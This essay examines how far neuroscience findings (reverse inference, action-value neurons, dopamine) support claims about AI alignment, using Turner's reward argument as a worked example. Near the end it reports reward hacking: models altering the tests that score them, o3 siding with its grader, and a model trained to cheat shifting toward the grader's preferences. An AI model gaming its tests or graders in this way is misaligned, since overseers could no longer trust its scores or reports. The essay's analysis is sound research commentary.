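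An alignment argument can draw a wrong inference from a sound experiment. Byrnes checked the salt experiment before he built on it in a 2020 forum post. Nearly every rat had changed its behaviour almost at once, the researchers had used control levers and control rats, and they seemed to have tested a single plausible hypothesis. He later marked the post as deprecated because of mistakes in his own explanation, not because the experiment had failed. It is worth checking for such corrections before relying on a forum post.

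Even a result that replicates may not apply to other populations or tasks. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* notes that a finding may hold up in similar people but fail in a group of a different age or background. Generalizing from a thirsty mouse to a person's ambitions is a much larger step. Zhu points out that the match between dopamine and prediction errors is strongest in the simple conditioning tasks where researchers established it, and that extending it to more complex choices is an assumption.

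### Reasoning backward from brain activity

Researchers scanned rats that were suckling pups or receiving cocaine. The striatum was more active during suckling, so they concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this *reverse inference*. It would be valid only if the striatum responded to reward and nothing else. But the striatum does other things, and Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum that hardly responded to reward.

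Poldrack used a database of 3,222 brain imaging comparisons to measure how strongly activity in a brain region indicates a particular mental process. A region around Broca's area, known for its role in language, was active in 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that did not. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a task involved language should raise that to 69 per cent after seeing the region active, so the activity is only weak evidence. Smaller regions provided stronger evidence because they were more selective.

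When researchers call a few activations in a language model "dopamine neurons", a reader should ask how often those activations also respond to something else, such as the difficulty of the question.

### Trying the method on a known system

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could tell whether the methods gave the right answer. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest affected only some of the games, so a careless researcher might have concluded that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Those transistors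 actually do simple jobs, such as adding numbers, that a particular game needs.

Many laboratories have reported "action-value neurons" in the striatum, which track how much reward an animal expects from a particular action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) ran the standard analysis for identifying these neurons on simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, and it classified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons. It did the same for 36 per cent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, even though the choices and rewards in the analysis came from a simulation unrelated to these animals. Firing rates and learned values both change slowly, so they often correlate by chance.

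They found a second problem that matters more for theories of value formation. They simulated a learner that used REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method in Turner's argument, and did not calculate values. The standard analysis still classified 38 per cent of the neurons representing its policy as action-value neurons. The analysis therefore could not distinguish a brain with a value function, which Byrnes's theory requires, from one that adjusts its policy directly.

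In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded by reanalysing their own recordings with stricter tests, and still found action-value signals in several areas of the rat brain, including the striatum. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* later added evidence from an intervention. It describes recordings from 5,109 striatal units in eight mice and concludes that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create such signals in at least some striatal neurons.

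The matter looked settled in the early studies, and by 2018 the evidence looked discredited, so it helps to look for disputes and read the replies. It also helps to ask what result each side would accept as a refutation, since critics have complained that both TD learning and Byrnes's account of dopamine can fit almost any recording.

### From the brain to the AI system

Whether a neuroscience result applies to an AI system depends on whether the system has the feature that produces the result. Most other differences between brains and AI systems are irrelevant to any given argument. For example, Kamin's blocking effect should appear in any learner, biological or artificial, that computes one error from the sum of its predictions. Compassion, if Byrnes is right, depends on inborn social circuits, which nobody has built into a language model.

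Zhu gives an example from public policy of a conclusion that can be justified without neuroscience. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth, and the government justified it without brain measurements. Zhu thinks such measurements could have helped to check whether a brain signal tracks a quantity in a model of addiction, and to distinguish people whose cravings override their interests from people who choose to smoke after weighing the downsides. The measurements could not have shown that health should count for more than the freedom to smoke.

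Zhu proposes four conditions for using brain data in policy. The signal must measure what researchers say it measures, the data must be able to distinguish between rival models of the decision, the analyst must state and defend a standard of what is good for people, and the policy must be fair and workable. The first two conditions largely overlap with the questions about reverse inference and known systems. Zhu does not ask whether the finding transfers to a different kind of mind, because the policies are for people.

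The demand for an explicit standard is a useful addition, because an argument that some form of training will give an AI system good values should specify which values count as good. Zhu adds that artificial systems have no equivalent of the measurement problem, but that the problem of choosing a standard applies to them in full. Nobody has yet tried Zhu's checklist on a body of published work, and Zhu admits that two analysts could apply it to the same policy and disagree. The seven questions have the same weakness.

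### A worked example

Consider the argument that people mostly do not seek stimulation of their reward circuits, so trained AI systems will not seek reward. Turner gives a more careful version in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he suggests that people come to care about things such as dogs, and that these learned values oppose the person they would become if they wireheaded. The chain has three claims:

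1. People mostly do not seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits.
2. The reason is that reward first taught them to care about other things, which they do not want to give up.
3. Trained AI systems will refrain from seeking reward for the same reason.

The claim about what people do is an everyday observation, and Turner's essay cites no experiment for it. Few people have had the opportunity, since the stimulation would require brain surgery. Rats given the opportunity press a bar for it repeatedly. Drugs are the nearest thing most people could get, and most people avoid heroin, but some do not. Turner agrees that some people strongly value reward, and calls this the strongest remaining evidence that a learner can come to want it. So the claim is probably true of people as they live now, but it is less certain what they would do if the stimulation were cheap and painless.

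The claim about why people would refuse the wire is a reverse inference from behaviour, and Poldrack notes that behavioural data have the same limits as brain scans. Someone might refuse because of the surgery, the law or what their family would think. Suppose 90 per cent of people with Turner's reason would refuse, and so would 60 per cent of people without it. If the probability that a person has Turner's reason starts at 50 per cent, a refusal raises it to only 60 per cent. The essay describes no experiment that could separate these motives. The dispute over dopamine hardly matters here, because Turner's explanation is compatible with every side of it.

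The claim about AI systems is the weakest. On Turner's account, people are protected because they care about dogs long before they hear of reward circuits. He would keep the reward button away from an AI system until it could foresee what pressing the button would do, and he compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib. Language models reverse this order because they read about reward in pre-training. They also don't need a surgeon to tamper with their reward, because a model that writes software can sometimes alter the tests that produce its score.

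Researchers can also test directly whether trained systems seek reward. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with the grader. They also trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 per cent towards whatever it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model. These results are hard to reconcile with a flat prediction that trained systems will not seek reward, though they do not show that a model wants reward for its own sake.

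Turner also argues from the mathematics of training that reward changes a network and need not become its goal, and this argument does not depend on the neuroscience. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that an AGI would have to plan extensively before it could wirehead, and that its other motivations, such as concern for people, would influence it during that planning. Both points support the conclusion that a trained system need not seek reward, which is weaker than the conclusion that it will not.

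### How the doubts multiply

Suppose a reader gives the claim about people a probability of 0.8. If that claim is true, the reader gives Turner's explanation 0.6, and if both are true, the claim about AI systems 0.5. The probability that the argument secures its conclusion is then

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

The numbers are illustrative. Even if the argument fails, the conclusion may be true for other reasons, such as the mathematics of training. If the reader gives it a 40 per cent chance in that case, its total probability is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.4, or about 0.54.

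The calculation also helps show where more research would be useful. If new studies made the claim about people certain, the product would rise only from 0.24 to 0.30, whereas it would rise to 0.38 if experiments on AI systems raised the probability of the last claim from 0.5 to 0.8.

### When a loose analogy is enough

Few arguments in this field would do well on all seven questions, but it would be a mistake to discard the rest. Poldrack thinks reverse inferences can suggest hypotheses for later experiments to test. Jonas and Kording doubt that today's large theories of the brain are accurate, but credit them with inspiring a lot of research. Temporal-difference learning grew out of models of animal conditioning that were known to be incomplete. Shard theory led to the maze network study, which was worth doing whether or not people have shards.

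Another reason for leniency is that a settled account of the brain may come too late to inform decisions about AI. Neuroscientists have been arguing about dopamine since the 1990s, while companies train new models every few months.

How strict to be depends on what someone wants to do with the argument:

| Use of the argument | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|
| Suggesting an experiment on an AI system | A plausible analogy and an affordable test |
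| Committing years of research to an idea | A replicated finding, a fair account of the dispute, and a result that would end the project |
| Choosing a training method | Evidence that it works on similar AI systems |
| Removing a safeguard | Direct evidence from the system in question, with neuroscience as support at most |

An argument should meet the highest standard when it is used to justify removing a safeguard, because a mistake there may be hard to reverse, whereas a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. The argument about reward circuits was therefore a good reason to test whether trained models seek reward, but it would be a poor reason to stop checking whether they do.
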